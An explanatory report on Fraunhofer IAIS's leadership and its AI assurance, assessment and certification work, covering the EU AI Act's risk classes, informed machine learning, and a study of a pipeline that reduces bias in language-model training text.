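# The leadership of Fraunhofer IAIS and its work on AI assurance and certification

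## What is Fraunhofer IAIS, and who leads it?

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) is a German institute for applied research in artificial intelligence (AI), headquartered in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Since 2019 its staff have worked on ways to test and certify AI systems. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system or process meets a defined standard. Stefan Wrobel directs the institute, and Dirk Hecker is his deputy. Christian Bauckhage is its lead scientist for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Maximilian Poretschkin heads the department for AI assurance and assessments.

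### An institute that lives on contracts

IAIS is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a nonprofit organisation for applied research founded in 1949. In April 2026, Fraunhofer reported having 74 institutes and independent research units in Germany and an annual budget of €3.6 billion. Fraunhofer (2026) reported a workforce of 31,000 when presenting its annual report for 2025.

The organisation's sources of funding set it apart from other public research bodies in Germany. Contract research made up €3.2 billion of the 2025 total, or 88 percent, according to Fraunhofer's *Finances*. The federal government and the states provide base funding in a ratio of 90 to 10, which covers no more than a third of contract research. The institutes have to earn the rest from companies and from public bodies that award project money competitively.

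Fraunhofer earned a record €966 million from industry in 2025, with €768 million from contracts and €198 million from licence fees. Publicly funded projects brought in €1,254 million, less than the year before. Federal ministries cut their project funding by 11 percent to €755 million, while the German states raised theirs by 23 percent to €186 million. These figures cover all of Fraunhofer, and the mix at IAIS may differ.

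Under this funding model, a researcher who wants to develop an AI test method usually needs a company or a ministry to pay for it, so outside funders influence which methods get built. IAIS also gets part of its income from the kinds of company whose AI systems it proposes to examine.

Those customers come from finance, law, healthcare, manufacturing, the car industry, media, retail and the public sector. In March 2026 Fraunhofer IAIS's *About us* page listed a staff of around 350, two further sites in Dresden and Heilbronn, and six departments. The institute's profile of itself gave the same headcount in June 2025. The staff build generative AI models, automate office processes and assess AI systems for customers. They also sell training courses, some of which lead to a personal certificate in data science or AI. Such a certificate attests to what a person has learned and is separate from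 the certification of AI systems.

IAIS also manages KI.NRW, the AI competence platform of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which helps companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, use research results. It coordinates the Fraunhofer Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, which includes more than 30 Fraunhofer institutes. It is one of four leading partners in the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, where computer scientists from the University of Bonn also work. Its staff work with other German institutions in MISSION KI, a national initiative, to develop and evaluate quality and testing standards for AI. Its researchers also help train large language models for European languages in the TrustLLM and OpenEuroLLM projects, so the institute helps build the kind of system that its assurance department examines.

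### The formal leadership

Three people form the steering committee, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Organization* page as it stood in May 2026: Wrobel as director, Hecker as deputy director and Marta Kreuzová as head of administration. Below them come six department heads:

- Kai Pervölz, Adaptive Reflective Teams
- Maximilian Poretschkin, AI Assurance and Assessments
- Tim Wirtz, Enterprise Information Integration
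- Rafet Sifa, Hybrid Intelligence
- Stefan Rüping, Knowledge Discovery
- Joachim Köhler, NetMedia

Katrin Berkler (communications), Gabriele Hühn (strategy) and Christian Bonkowski (IT services) manage the central divisions. A board of trustees, with members from industry, science and the public sector, advises the management.

The institute's leadership appears unchanged since then. In October 2026, another version of the *Organization* page, at an older web address, listed the same steering committee and still showed Poretschkin in his post. It listed only four department heads, without Wirtz and Rüping, more likely because the page was outdated than because the institute had reorganised.

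Christian Bauckhage is lead scientist for machine learning at Fraunhofer IAIS, according to the institute's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage* (June 2026). He is not on the steering committee and does not head a department.

Bauckhage has also been scientific director of Fraunhofer's machine-learning centre, which links IAIS with other Fraunhofer institutes that work on industrial mathematics, scientific computing, and optronics and image processing. The centre has changed its name over the years. In November 2025 it was called the Fraunhofer Technology Hub Machine Learning, with Wrobel as director, Hecker as deputy director and Bauckhage as scientific director. An undated speaker biography, the RTO Innovation Summit's *Christian Bauckhage*, lists both his titles, but the institute's profile of June 2026 omits the centre, so his scientific directorship is certain only up to November 2025. The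 posts that Wrobel and Hecker held at the centre are also certain only up to then, although a biography of Wrobel that was online in August 2026 still included his, under the centre's older name.

### Stefan Wrobel

Wrobel studied computer science in Bonn and at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, concentrating on AI, and took his doctorate in Dortmund. According to the Lamarr Institute's page *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel*, he also worked in Berlin and Sankt Augustin, became a professor of computer science in Magdeburg, and moved to his present chair at the University of Bonn in 2002. The university describes his post as a joint position with Fraunhofer IAIS. His official biographies do not give the date he became director. Shadowwiki's *Stefan Wrobel*, a copy of a German Wikipedia article, gives 2007, which is plausible but rests on a weak source.

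He researches data mining and machine learning, which involve automatically finding patterns in large collections of data and using them to make predictions and decisions. He was a founding member of the International Machine Learning Society. The German Informatics Society has made him a fellow and named him one of the formative figures in the history of German AI.

Wrobel also holds several offices outside the institute. In May 2026, the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel* page listed him as head of the department for information systems and AI in its Institute of Computer Science, co-director of the Lamarr Institute, and executive director of the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology (b-it). He has been one of b-it's directors since 2014. He is also speaker of Fraunhofer's Big Data and AI Alliance and deputy chairman of its group of institutes for information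 and communication technology. The North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts admitted him in May 2024, as the University of Bonn reported in *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel is a new member* (2024). The academy has around 280 full members and admitted ten people that year.

### Dirk Hecker

Hecker studied geoinformatics in Cologne and Bonn and came to AI through spatial data. He received his doctorate from the University of Cologne and is now professor of data analytics at the University of Siegen, one of IAIS's partner universities in research and teaching.

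His other posts are largely managerial. The Lamarr Institute's page *Prof. Dr. Dirk Hecker* lists him as head of the Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation Centre in Heilbronn, where IAIS develops self-learning software agents. He and Wrobel, the institute's two most senior people, also lead the Big Data and AI Alliance, which links IAIS to the rest of Fraunhofer's AI research. Hecker is its managing director and Wrobel its speaker. Hecker also sits on the board of directors of the Fraunhofer Academy, which provides Fraunhofer's professional training. The Lamarr Institute, where he is an associated principal investigator for human-centred AI systems, lists his current subjects as generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and trustworthy AI. People in this field use "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that meets stated requirements such as reliability,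 fairness, transparency, security, privacy and human control.

### Christian Bauckhage

Bauckhage studied computer science and physics in Bielefeld, was a research intern at the French institute INRIA in Grenoble, and received his doctorate in computer science from Bielefeld University in 2002. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage* page, he then worked at the Centre for Vision Research at York University in Toronto and at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories in Berlin before the University of Bonn appointed him in 2008. He is a professor of computer science there, specializing in pattern recognition, and like Wrobel he is a co-director of the Lamarr Institute. The two also share a machine-learning laboratory at the university, where both still led research groups in September 2026. In 2025 Bauckhage was the speaker of the university's AI Think Tank, which deals with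 the use of AI in research, teaching and administration, according to the University of Bonn's *AI is a Must-Have for Anyone Who Wants to Do Top-Level Research* (2025).

He has more than 200 publications and four patents. Little of his recent work concerns testing AI systems. Many of the papers since 2020 on his institute profile deal with language models for financial documents, and several of those mention the auditing of company accounts. Others deal with quantum computing, which the institute calls his main current interest. Two publications from 2021 come closer to assurance. One is a book chapter on trustworthy, transparent and robust machine learning, written with Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Paaß. The other, written with Tim Wirtz and other colleagues, presents a method that uses street maps to validate the image analysis of self-driving cars.

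### Four terms, and a bank that scores borrowers

People who write about AI testing use several similar-sounding terms, and the differences between them matter for what IAIS set out to do. A bank, for example, might use a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history.

An **AI assessment** is a structured examination of one AI application against stated criteria. For a credit-scoring model, an examiner might compare how often it rejects reliable borrowers among women and among men, test whether incomplete applications make the score jump, and check whether a loan officer can find out why an applicant scored badly. Each check needs a criterion set beforehand, such as the largest acceptable gap in error rates. Choosing these criteria is much of the difficulty, because "fair" can mean equal approval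 rates or equal error rates, and a model that satisfies one may fail the other.

**AI assurance** is the wider work of making the system meet its requirements and producing evidence that it does. An assessment supplies part of that evidence. Assurance starts before the model is finished, when the developers choose which past loans to train it on, and continues after launch, when the bank checks whether the scores stay accurate as the economy changes.

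**Certification** adds an independent body, which formally states that a system or process meets a defined standard. Customers and regulators can then rely on that body's judgement without repeating the tests. A certificate may cover an organisation's processes rather than its individual AI models. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a bank could be certified under it and still run a scoring model that treats some applicants unfairly.

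**Conformity assessment** is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements, in this case those of the EU AI Act. For a credit-scoring system, the provider carries out the procedure itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. No outside body has to examine the system, so a provider can legally put a credit-scoring model on the European market without any certificate. An institute that wants independent certification to become common therefore has to find other reasons for companies to want it.

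### The AI Act's risk classes and timetable

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties according to risk. Lawyers usually speak of four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices outright. One example is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their general behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated matters. The first bans have applied since February 2025.
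- **High risk.** Providers may sell these systems but must manage their risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. They must also complete a conformity assessment.
- **Limited risk.** The duties here concern openness. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, has to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
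- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other everyday software fall here, and the Act adds no significant duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

High-risk systems fall into two groups with different dates. The first covers uses that the Act lists by name, in areas such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The list includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness, but software that detects financial fraud is exempt. The second covers AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as machinery and medical devices, where an outside body often takes part in the conformity assessment.

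The duties for the listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for products in August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards providers need to show compliance were not ready. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, so the provider of the bank's scoring model has sixteen more months than under the original Act.

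## What have Wrobel, Hecker and Bauckhage said about trustworthy AI?

Wrobel has mostly argued for testing and certifying AI systems. Hecker has presented trustworthiness as a selling point for German industry, and Bauckhage has worked on machine learning that draws on expert knowledge. Talks and interviews show how they argue more reliably than quotes in press releases, which a press office often drafts or polishes. Those quotes still show what a director was willing to endorse publicly.

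### Wrobel's case for certification

In 2019 Fraunhofer IAIS led a team of computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers who wanted accredited examiners to certify AI applications. Wrobel said in the institute's press release *White paper* that certification should help establish "quality standards for AI made in Europe", ensure a responsible approach to the technology and promote fair competition.

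He did not explain how a certificate makes competition fairer. Presumably, a supplier who skips careful testing can charge less, and customers cannot see the difference. A certificate would let them see it, provided that no supplier can get one without testing carefully.

### The 2022 keynote

Three years later, in his keynote *Assessing AI Trustworthiness* on 13 December, Wrobel (2022) asked whether such assessment is a necessity, a potential or an illusion. In the first half of his slides, he gave three reasons a business should care: to get reliable value from AI, to meet society's expectations and protect the brand, and to comply with the law.

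His example for the first reason was a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in scans. In the laboratory it was more than 90 percent accurate, about the level of human experts. Google then deployed it with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, and researchers followed its use in 11 clinics over eight months. The system rejected over 20 percent of cases because the scans were poor. Staff had to retake scans or look after the patients affected, and cloud-based processing caused long delays.

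The model was accurate, so an examiner who tested only the model would probably have passed it. The problems came from the scans, the staffing and the cloud processing. The case is a good argument for examining an AI system where people use it, but a weaker one for certifying models in general.

Wrobel also cited a survey of 1,005 managers in 14 countries, which the consultancy BCG ran in May 2022. The three main obstacles to using AI were lack of trust in it, scarce expertise and a limited supply of AI products, each named by between 67 and 78 percent of the managers. All of the managers made decisions about climate or AI in their organisations, so they did not represent managers in general, and the figures do not show that a certificate would have changed their minds.

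To describe what society expects, he turned the usual requirements for trustworthy AI into six questions, such as whether people can understand how a system works and decides. He gave the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, as the legal reason, and went through the draft's duties for high-risk systems.

In the second half of the keynote, Wrobel discussed how to make AI trustworthy, starting with standards. IAIS was working with DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, to review more than 30,000 existing standards and find out which of them suit AI, and was building a prototype AI tool to help with the reading. He then turned to management systems, the policies, resources and controls an organisation uses to govern its AI.

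He presented the AI Assessment Catalog, the institute's guideline for designing and examining individual AI applications. An examiner starts from the risks of an application in its particular setting and turns them into criteria, measurable if possible. The developers' measures and test results must then support an argument that the application meets those criteria. The measures fall into four groups: data, the AI component, its embedding and its operation. The Thai clinics' problems would have belonged mainly to embedding and operation.

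He gave two examples from practice. IAIS had assessed a media company's prototype for writing football reports, looking at reliability, transparency, and autonomy and control. It was also the technology partner of the insurer Munich Re, whose CertAI service examined both the development process and the product and awarded a quality seal. He ended with a visual tool that lets an examiner pick out subgroups of data, such as certain CT scans of the head, and look for patterns in a neural network's predictions.

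The final slide repeats the title and gives no written answer. The order of the argument implies that assessment is necessary, and that standards, the Catalog and software tools make it feasible. The possibility that it is an illusion gets the least attention. No slide covers the faults an assessment might miss, or how often assessments have found faults that developers had overlooked. Wrobel may have discussed this in the talk itself. His institute sells assessments, so he had an interest in the answer.

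### From certification to assurance

In February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS announced its department for AI assurance in the press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025). In it, Wrobel said that companies wanted quality assurance that was technically sound, compliant with regulations and economical. The department would help the institute cover everything from classical systems to generative AI.

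In 2019 he spoke of aims that concern the public: standards, responsibility and fair competition. In 2025 he spoke of what customers want, including a reasonable price, and did not mention certification. By then the law had changed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its first bans took effect in February 2025, so companies had legal duties to worry about as well as their reputation.

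This does not prove he had given up on certification, because a quote announcing a new service will naturally be about customers. He still wanted companies to show how well their AI meets outside requirements, and he still argued for this partly in business terms.

### Hecker: trust as a German export

Hecker gave his fullest account in *AI in voice assistants*, an interview with Diplomatisches Magazin. The interview is undated, but he said the institute had recently presented its Catalog, which suggests 2021. He thought Germany had almost lost the race for the big consumer internet platforms, but that AI in industry was still at an early stage and German companies could combine their sensors and machines with AI and export the result. To do this, he said, Germany had to master the technology, train skilled workers and offer AI researchers attractive opportunities.

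In this plan, trustworthiness is a mark of quality. German machines already have a good reputation, and Hecker wanted German AI to earn one by being transparent, robust, safe, free of discrimination and careful with data. He called this "another German and European seal of quality". He meant a reputation more than a formal certificate, although he pointed to the Catalog as a sign of progress.

The weak point is demand, since Hecker gave no evidence that foreign buyers would choose trustworthy AI from Germany or pay more for it. Wrobel's survey does not provide that evidence either, because a manager who distrusts AI would not necessarily trust German AI more. Hecker's examples were also rather modest: processing forms in public offices, speech recognition that lets the broadcaster ARD search its recordings for quotes, and live subtitles for the Saxon parliament, where users mostly need to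 know that the words are right.

He has been promoting training since before the institute began its work on certifying AI. He and Wrobel signed the foreword to a Fraunhofer-Allianz Big Data brochure, apparently from February 2018, that advertised courses and certificates for data scientists. Data managers, for example, would learn how to protect data in large systems.

Hecker also co-wrote the institute's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which shows that he backs their approach but not which ideas are his. He wrote a textbook on AI with Gerhard Paaß, a lead scientist at IAIS. His author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists explainable AI among his subjects and describes him as an expert and auditor on AI in various committees, but it names no audits. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network*, he took up his professorship in Siegen in May 2025 and covers generative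 and trustworthy AI there.

Hecker may no longer run the Big Data and AI Alliance. *Inside Fraunhofer*, an undated interview from the AI, Data and Quantum Summit, lists Sonja Holl-Supra as its managing director, while the Lamarr Institute lists Hecker. In that interview, Holl-Supra spoke for the alliance on trust and named the Catalog, test standards, explainability and training as its contributions.

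### Bauckhage: building knowledge into the model

Bauckhage has concentrated on an earlier stage, building the model. His speaker biography for the RTO Innovation Summit describes his focus as hybrid systems that learn from data and also use expert knowledge, so that people can explain and trace the systems' decisions. *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), makes the fullest case for this approach. Bauckhage is one of its 14 authors, so he shares its position, but the wording may not be his.

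They define informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge. The knowledge must exist before training, be separate from the data and enter the learning process explicitly. They give several reasons for using prior knowledge. There may be too little data to train a good model, and a model that learns only from data may break natural laws or fail to meet regulatory or security guidelines. People also have a greater need to understand models as they become more complex.

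Developers can add the knowledge at four points: in the training data, for instance through simulations; in the structure of the model; in the learning algorithm; or in a check of the finished model's output. The third is the easiest to show with numbers. Training adjusts a model to make its loss, a measure of how badly it is doing, as small as possible. In informed machine learning the loss can have three parts:

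total loss = λ₁ × (error on the labelled data) + λ₂ × (complexity of the model) + λ₃ × (violation of known laws)

The developer chooses the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which set how much each part counts.

One of the survey's examples is a lake, where deeper water must be at least as dense as the water above it. Suppose a model predicts a density of 999.1 kg per cubic metre at a depth of 5 metres and 998.8 at 10 metres. The prediction breaks the rule by 0.3. If λ₃ is 10, this adds 3 to the loss, and training pushes the model away from such predictions. If the two values were swapped, the penalty would be zero. The penalty depends only on the depths and the model's predictions, so the model can learn from places where nobody has measured the density.

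A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, so if λ₃ is small, the model may break the rule to fit the data better. A wrong rule would push the model towards wrong answers. Obeying a law of physics also doesn't make a model easy to understand. The lake model could still be a large neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

Bauckhage's colleagues addressed the last point in a later survey that he did not co-author, *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021). They noted that the earlier survey treated interpretability as a side effect, and described methods that pursue it more directly. For example, some film recommendation systems have to reason along the links of a knowledge graph, a network of facts about films and users, so a person can follow the path that led to a suggestion. Beckh and colleagues also warned that an explanation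 can seem helpful to users without being correct. Researchers usually have nothing to check it against, because they would first need to know how the model really decides.

Building knowledge into a model and testing the finished application are different ways to earn trust, but the same rule can be used for both. An examiner could count how often the finished lake model predicts lighter water below heavier water. Von Rueden and colleagues suggest discarding such predictions or marking them as suspicious. The test should use new depths, since training has already pushed the model to obey the rule at the depths it was trained on. In Wrobel's keynote, the measures that support an assurance argument range from design decisions to testing, so a penalty in the loss for breaking the rule could be part of the evidence.

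However, built-in knowledge cannot replace the test. Physics does not determine what counts as a fair credit score, and a better-informed model would not have fixed the poor scans in Thailand. Wrobel supports both approaches. In Fraunhofer's undated interview *Into a new dimension with Informed Machine Learning*, he said that combining data with expert knowledge assures transparent and reliable results, which is a stronger claim than the two surveys support.

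### Generative AI, agents and risk

Bauckhage has been the most concrete of the three about generative AI. In his September 2025 interview with the University of Bonn, he called himself an optimist but warned that AI can produce plausible statements that are false. He said students should therefore learn to check results as well as to write and program. He also recommended trying out AI in secure environments that pass no data to third parties. His advice relies heavily on the user's judgement, and he did not mention certification.

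Fraunhofer IAIS's *Research on Artificial Intelligence* lists a keynote Wrobel gave at the 2024 Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, on generative AI's "transformative potential for Germany and beyond". In his 2025 quote, he adds only that the institute can help assure generative AI systems.

Hecker has said more about agents. In a photo caption in the idw press release *Generative KI und Agentensysteme für Finanzwirtschaft, Verwaltung und weitere Branchen*, he predicted that generative and agentic AI would underlie the core processes of many industries, and welcomed closer cooperation with the consultancy Sopra Steria. The quote is undated and contains nothing about testing agents. The Heilbronn centre for software agents that he heads opened in December 2024, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Research on agentic AI*. The institute describes the centre's direction as a move from "human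 in the loop" to "agent in the loop". Human control is one of the requirements for trustworthy AI, and Hecker doesn't explain in the quote how it fits with this move.

Of the three, Hecker has said the most about European sovereignty. In the interview of about 2021, he argued that if Germany leaves AI expertise to others, it will lose responsibility for decisive parts of its technology. He linked this to Europe's standards on data protection and ethics, and wanted government and business to invest more. The 2025 press release on the new department also mentions sovereignty, but in the institute's own text, not in Wrobel's quote. Bauckhage did not raise it in his 2025 interview.

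In these talks and interviews, none of the three discusses large-scale dangers such as losing control of advanced AI. In his keynote, Wrobel treats a risk as a possible malfunction or unintended behaviour of one application in a particular setting. This definition works for an eye-screening system or a football report, but it is harder to apply to an agent that can take on many kinds of task, because the examiner cannot list all the settings in advance.

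## How did Maximilian Poretschkin's group become a department, and who works in it?

Maximilian Poretschkin, who runs the institute's work on testing AI, has a background in mathematical physics. He studied physics and mathematics in Bonn and Amsterdam, and won an award for the best dissertation at the University of Bonn in 2015, according to his conference profile, Researchr's *Maximilian Poretschkin*. He then did postdoctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania and worked for the strategy consultancy Bain & Company. He joined Fraunhofer IAIS in 2018, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Dr. Maximilian Poretschkin* page.

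### From project to department

In 2019 Poretschkin led the institute's part of the project on certifying AI. The project's white paper, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, lists him and the Cologne law professor Frauke Rostalski as project leaders. By April 2023 he was "Head of safe AI and AI certification", according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023). Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) lists him as team leader for "KI-Absicherung und Zertifizierung" (AI assurance and certification). The two titles may describe the same post, because *Absicherung* can mean either making something safe or providing assurance for it.

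On 17 February 2025, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that Maximilian Poretschkin would head its sixth department, AI Assurance and Assessments, and credited him with building it up. Neither the new name nor Wrobel's comment on the launch mentioned certification, but it remained among the department's tasks. That August, the institute advertised for someone to prepare laws and standards as a basis for testing and certification (*Expert (m/w/d) for AI governance*, 2025).

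Fraunhofer IAIS does not appear to publish the department's headcount or budget, so it is unclear whether the group grew when it became a department. The institute had about 380 employees at the time, slightly more than the roughly 350 it reported later. Poretschkin already led a team, so the department may have begun largely with people who already worked for him.

Fraunhofer IAIS advertised at least four jobs in the department in 2025. An early advertisement was for researchers with degrees in computer science, physics, mathematics or a related field such as legal informatics. The next job, *Data Scientist für vertrauenswürdige KI*, included audits of systems that customers already use and forensic methods for detecting attacks on AI in critical infrastructure. The governance post in August was also open to graduates in law, economics and politics. The fourth job, *Student assistant for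 AI governance*, required no programming.

The advertisements show that the department wanted people who could work on rules and company processes as well as on software. The three graduate posts came with two-year contracts that the institute could extend, which fits an organisation that depends on project money. Any of these posts could have been meant to replace someone who was leaving, so the advertisements do not prove that the department grew.

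### The staff

Fabian Malms works on governance at IAIS, where he has led ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("Certified AI"), the institute's project on test criteria, tools and standards. He holds two master's degrees in law from Maastricht and spent ten years in finance, partly in compliance, according to his AIDAQ conference speaker page, *Fabian Malms*. At a large European bank, he helped set up an AI laboratory and oversaw the introduction of several AI systems.

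Rebekka Görge is a senior data scientist who studies bias in language models. She led the institute's work on MISSION KI in 2024 and 2025, advises public authorities and teaches courses, according to the University of Bonn's *Rebekka Görge* page. An older profile, the Lamarr Institute's *Rebekka Görge*, lists her in Poretschkin's former team, so she was there before the department existed.

Michael Mock, who has one of the longest records in this work, co-wrote the 2019 white paper and the AI Assessment Catalog. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the catalog's English edition. Anna Schmitz, its second author, has also reviewed international standards on bias and data quality with Poretschkin. Elena Haedecke has worked with Görge and Mock on ScrutinAI, a tool for finding weaknesses in neural networks. Sebastian Schmidt, a data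 scientist for trustworthy AI, presented a game at the 2024 Hannover Messe in which visitors considered which decisions to leave to algorithms. Lennard Helmer is a research engineer who works on how companies develop AI.

The current staff are harder to establish. Poretschkin's post and Görge's affiliation are confirmed for May 2026. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, December 2025) lists IAIS as the affiliation of Görge, Schmitz, Mock, Helmer and Sujan Sai Gannamaneni. Malms's undated speaker page names the department, so it must date from around the department's launch or later. In mid-2025, Daniel Becker, a co-author of the Catalog, answered questions about the data scientist's job.

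For others, the latest evidence is older. Haedecke's affiliation is certain only up to January 2025, when Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025), *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, came out. Angelika Voss, another co-author of the Catalog, last appears in April 2024, on the author list of Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. Either may still work at Fraunhofer IAIS. Author lists usually give the institute without the department, so some of these people may belong to other departments.

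### Eighty controls for the AI Act

The department analyses legal and technical requirements, helps customers implement them, tests AI systems and runs courses, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. Its customers include start-ups, public authorities and companies in the DAX 40, Germany's main share index. Poretschkin said in 2025 that his team had examined many applications since publishing the Catalog, but he gave no figure.

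One of the services dates from August 2024, the month the AI Act came into force. It starts with a workshop where people from different parts of a company draw up a plan, as described in Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024). The company then sets goals and limits for its use of AI and decides who is responsible for what. Guidelines for judging quality and risk become part of the development process, and the company tests them on its first applications.

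Helmer said the team had broken the Act down into more than 80 controls, spread over the phases of development. They also connect risk management to MLOps, the routine developers follow to build, release and monitor machine-learning models, so that a company can quantify some risks. At the bank that scores borrowers, one control might require developers to record the source of the data on past loans before they train the model. Another might block a release if the error rates for men and women differ by more than a set amount.

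The announcement contains neither the list of controls nor the name of a company that has completed the process. Many of the European standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements did not yet exist, so the controls reflected the institute's own reading of the law. A company that followed all the controls would have had better records and fewer surprises, but no guarantee that a regulator would agree with that reading.

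### Removing bias from training text

Another service is a pipeline that finds and reduces bias in the text used to train language models. Fraunhofer IAIS says it is developing this for an unnamed international technology corporation. The December 2025 paper describes a pipeline of this kind. One of its 13 authors works at Huawei, so Huawei is a possible client, though the affiliation alone doesn't establish this.

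The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model helps compile lists of words that identify each group, such as women and men.
2. The program uses these words to measure how unequally the groups appear in the text.
3. It scores sentences for stereotypes, using linguistic signs, and removes the strongest ones.
4. It adds copies of sentences in which the under-represented group replaces the other. "He is an engineer" might gain the companion "She is an engineer". An improved version also checks grammar and context, since a careless swap can produce nonsense or false statements.

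The researchers tested the components on gender, religion and age, and the pipeline did reduce both kinds of bias in the text. They then fine-tuned three language models, that is, trained them further, on text corrected for gender bias. Crucially, they also fine-tuned the same models on the original text, to separate the effect of the correction from that of any extra training. The results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, show why this matters:

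| Model | RedditBias score (0 is best) | Imbalance for "male" jobs | Imbalance for "female" jobs | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.29 towards men | 0.21 towards women | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on original text | −1.16 | 0.30 towards men | 0.10 towards women | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on corrected text | −1.55 | 0.03 towards men | 0.24 towards women | 54.6% |

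RedditBias is a standard bias test, and HellaSwag measures general performance. The middle columns show results from the researchers' own test, in which the model completes sentences about stereotypically male or female occupations 2,000 times.

The large improvement on RedditBias between the first and last rows probably came from fine-tuning itself rather than the correction, since the original text did even better. The loss of accuracy probably came from fine-tuning too, since it was no smaller with the original text.

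The correction almost removed the imbalance for stereotypically male jobs, which ordinary fine-tuning left unchanged, but it left a larger imbalance for stereotypically female jobs than either alternative. Görge and colleagues attribute this to adding sentences only for the disadvantaged group, which gave the model more examples of women in stereotypically male jobs but no additional examples of men in stereotypically female ones.

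On its services page, the institute promises that the pipeline makes language models fairer. The paper shows only that it makes the text less biased, with mixed effects on the model. The researchers fine-tuned on only 18.7 million tokens (words or parts of words). A model trained from scratch on corrected text might respond better, but they did not test that. They recommend that others compare all three conditions, which may prove more useful than the pipeline itself.

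### Why the group tests applications

The group's older test tools suit models with a narrow task. ScrutinAI, for example, helps an examiner check whether a model that reads CT scans misses some kinds of abnormality more often than others. Another method, uncertAInty, has a neural network estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, so that a person can take over when it is high. In 2024 Poretschkin explained that the general approach is to define exactly where the system will work, describe the possible inputs by their features, and search that space for errors. For a camera that inspects machine parts, the features might be the lighting, the angle and the type of defect.

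This is practically impossible for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, because nobody can describe all their possible inputs. In their 2024 paper, Mock and colleagues concluded that trustworthiness can be shown only for a specific application, not for a foundation model in general. They gave three reasons.

Tests can provide evidence about a defined task, but a foundation model has an open-ended number of tasks. Requirements also conflict, for example when a more accurate model reproduces unfairness in the data, and people can decide which matters more only by considering the application's purpose. The same function can also carry very different risks. A camera that recognises people might switch on the light at someone's front door or help a regional train run without a driver.

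Their procedure therefore starts with the application's purpose and risks. Developers then choose measures and limits, select a foundation model, gather suitable test data, test the finished application and monitor it in use.

The argument is convincing for the camera but weaker for a general chatbot. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that offering a model to the public as a chatbot gives it a purpose, though possibly a very broad one. If the purpose is that broad, the application is almost as hard to test as the underlying model. They also accept that someone should examine the foundation models themselves, but expect the models' powerful providers to cooperate only if regulators or customers pressure them.

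Later papers deal with the practical problems of assessment. Rebekka Görge's publication list on dblp, last updated in January 2026, includes a paper comparing how assessment frameworks around the world combine separate risks into an overall result. The choice of method matters because an average could hide a serious fairness problem behind good marks for reliability. Another paper from 2025, by Maximilian Pintz, Schmitz and colleagues, helps examiners choose among the many available test methods.

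### A symposium on doing it at scale

Assessing one AI application takes a lot of expert work, and the group wanted to know how examiners could assess many. In autumn 2024, Görge, Haedecke, Malms, Poretschkin and Schmitz organised "Scaling AI Assessments", a two-day symposium in Cologne. It brought together researchers, start-ups, companies that use AI, and firms that already test and certify other products. Bertrand Braunschweig of the French research programme Confiance.ai and Roberto Zicari of the Z-Inspection initiative gave the keynotes, and a panel of lawyers discussed generative AI under the AI Act.

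The proceedings contain 15 papers, three of them on certification. In the preface, Görge and colleagues wrote that the first commercial assessments were just emerging and that nobody had yet established a definitive procedure. They thought assessment could grow as a business only with automation. The preface came out in January 2025, about five years after the institute had planned to begin certifying AI applications and a month before it announced the department.

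### Poretschkin on the AI Act

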